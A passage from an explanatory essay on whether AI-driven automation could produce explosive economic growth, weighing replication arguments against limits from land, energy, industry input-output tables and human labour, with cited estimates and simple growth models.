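where s is the share of output that the economy saves. With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000, which was also their estimate of the actual cost at the hardware prices of the time. That estimate left out robot bodies and relied on a very uncertain guess about how much computing a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, a machine worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Cheaper hardware would relax the condition again.

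The problem of shared customers also arises on a larger scale. Doubling a human population doubles its customers as well as its workers, but machine workers add no customers, so each person would have to consume much more. Erdil and Besiroglu take this objection seriously but note that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude, without any new products. Binder estimates that the whole world could live like a wealthy American with somewhat over ten times today's physical output. Besides, the fastest-growing economy in his calculations mostly makes machinery, materials and energy for its own use.

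### Land and energy

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the replication argument gives constant returns only when all physical inputs, including land and energy, increase in proportion. If investment can't increase land and energy, returns to the remaining inputs may be lower. They therefore calculate how low these returns could be before growth stopped accelerating.

Whether growth accelerates despite fixed factors depends on research. One estimate implies, in the model that uses it, that doubling the resources for research eventually makes the whole economy about 1.25 times as productive, or 2 to the power 0.32. Growth accelerates if this exponent and the exponent of the inputs that investment can increase add up to more than 1. Those inputs therefore need an exponent above 0.68, which leaves less than 0.32 for fixed factors. Hanson's figure of 0.77 would meet this condition.

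However, such models are extremely sensitive to their exponents. In a version where technology improves with experience, Hanson found that reducing the exponent of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, as machines took over a little of the work, shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The exponents may also change. If energy complements machines as closely as electricity complements chips, an energy shortage will matter more and more as machines multiply.

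Some limit must exist, and Erdil and Besiroglu ask how soon growth would reach it. By their figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,100 times as much energy as people use, and habitable land covers about 67 times the area that is built up. If every unit of output keeps needing as much land and energy as it does now, the room would last this long:

| Resource | Possible increase | Years at 30% growth | Years if output doubles annually |
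|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | × 1,100 | 27 | 10 |
| Land | × 67 | 16 | 6 |

The energy figure is generous, because collecting all the sunlight would require covering the oceans and the farmland. Even so, the table supports their conclusion that these limits are unlikely to prevent a period of very fast growth, though it also implies that the period would be short. They concede that capital might not accumulate so quickly either. The fastest growth they cite is China's, about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its peak.

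*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* is more pessimistic. In its simulation, fossil and other non-renewable fuels run out and the economy has to run on renewable energy, with solar collectors in space as the next step. Slower growth in demand only delays this. But the simulation fixes the growth of demand in advance, so it can't show whether people would use less energy as it became scarce.

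*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why a growth model can be useful even if it eventually fails. Suppose a quantity A grows according to

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is a ceiling. When A is at 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of its original rate, and when it is halfway there, at 50%. Early growth therefore looks exponential and gives almost no warning of where the ceiling is. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, similarly ask how fast robots could be doubling by the time they reach the Earth's carrying capacity.

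Binder replaces the exponents with American government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and adds the robots and chips needed to replace their workers. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to find the fastest rate at which such industries can expand together. Binder finds that output doubles about once a year if the economy reinvests everything, and every 20 months if it reinvests half. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

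Energy is the tightest limit in calculations of this kind. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, which uses the same tables, calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, including the indirect inputs to that capital. No economy can keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry can replace itself. If power stations took two years to replace themselves, the economy could not keep doubling every year, however quickly it could build robots.

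Binder argues that other resources matter less. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. If the economy replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs, output would take closer to two years than one to double. In a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one participant said that oil supplies rule out an economy ten times as large. Another replied that industry can make oil from coal or natural gas, though it would have to do so on a far larger scale.

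The tables record what industries buy from one another and the equipment and structures they own, so they may miss things that a firm uses without buying, such as a river that cools a power station. The method also assumes constant returns, because it multiplies the inputs that each unit of output needed in 2017 by whatever output the economy reaches. Binder acknowledges that the method leaves out the rising cost of extracting raw materials.

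People's work could also remain a fixed factor. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) objects to Restrepo's result because some essential physical tasks may be impossible to automate at any cost. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that those workers could do the remaining task, but in Restrepo's model people with a given skill can do only certain kinds of work. If the remaining task were repairing power lines, a great many people would need training before output could grow twentyfold.

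If the limits on land and energy were ten times as high as Erdil and Besiroglu suppose, an economy that doubled every year would reach them only three or four years later. If the limits were a tenth as high, it would run out of land in less than three years.
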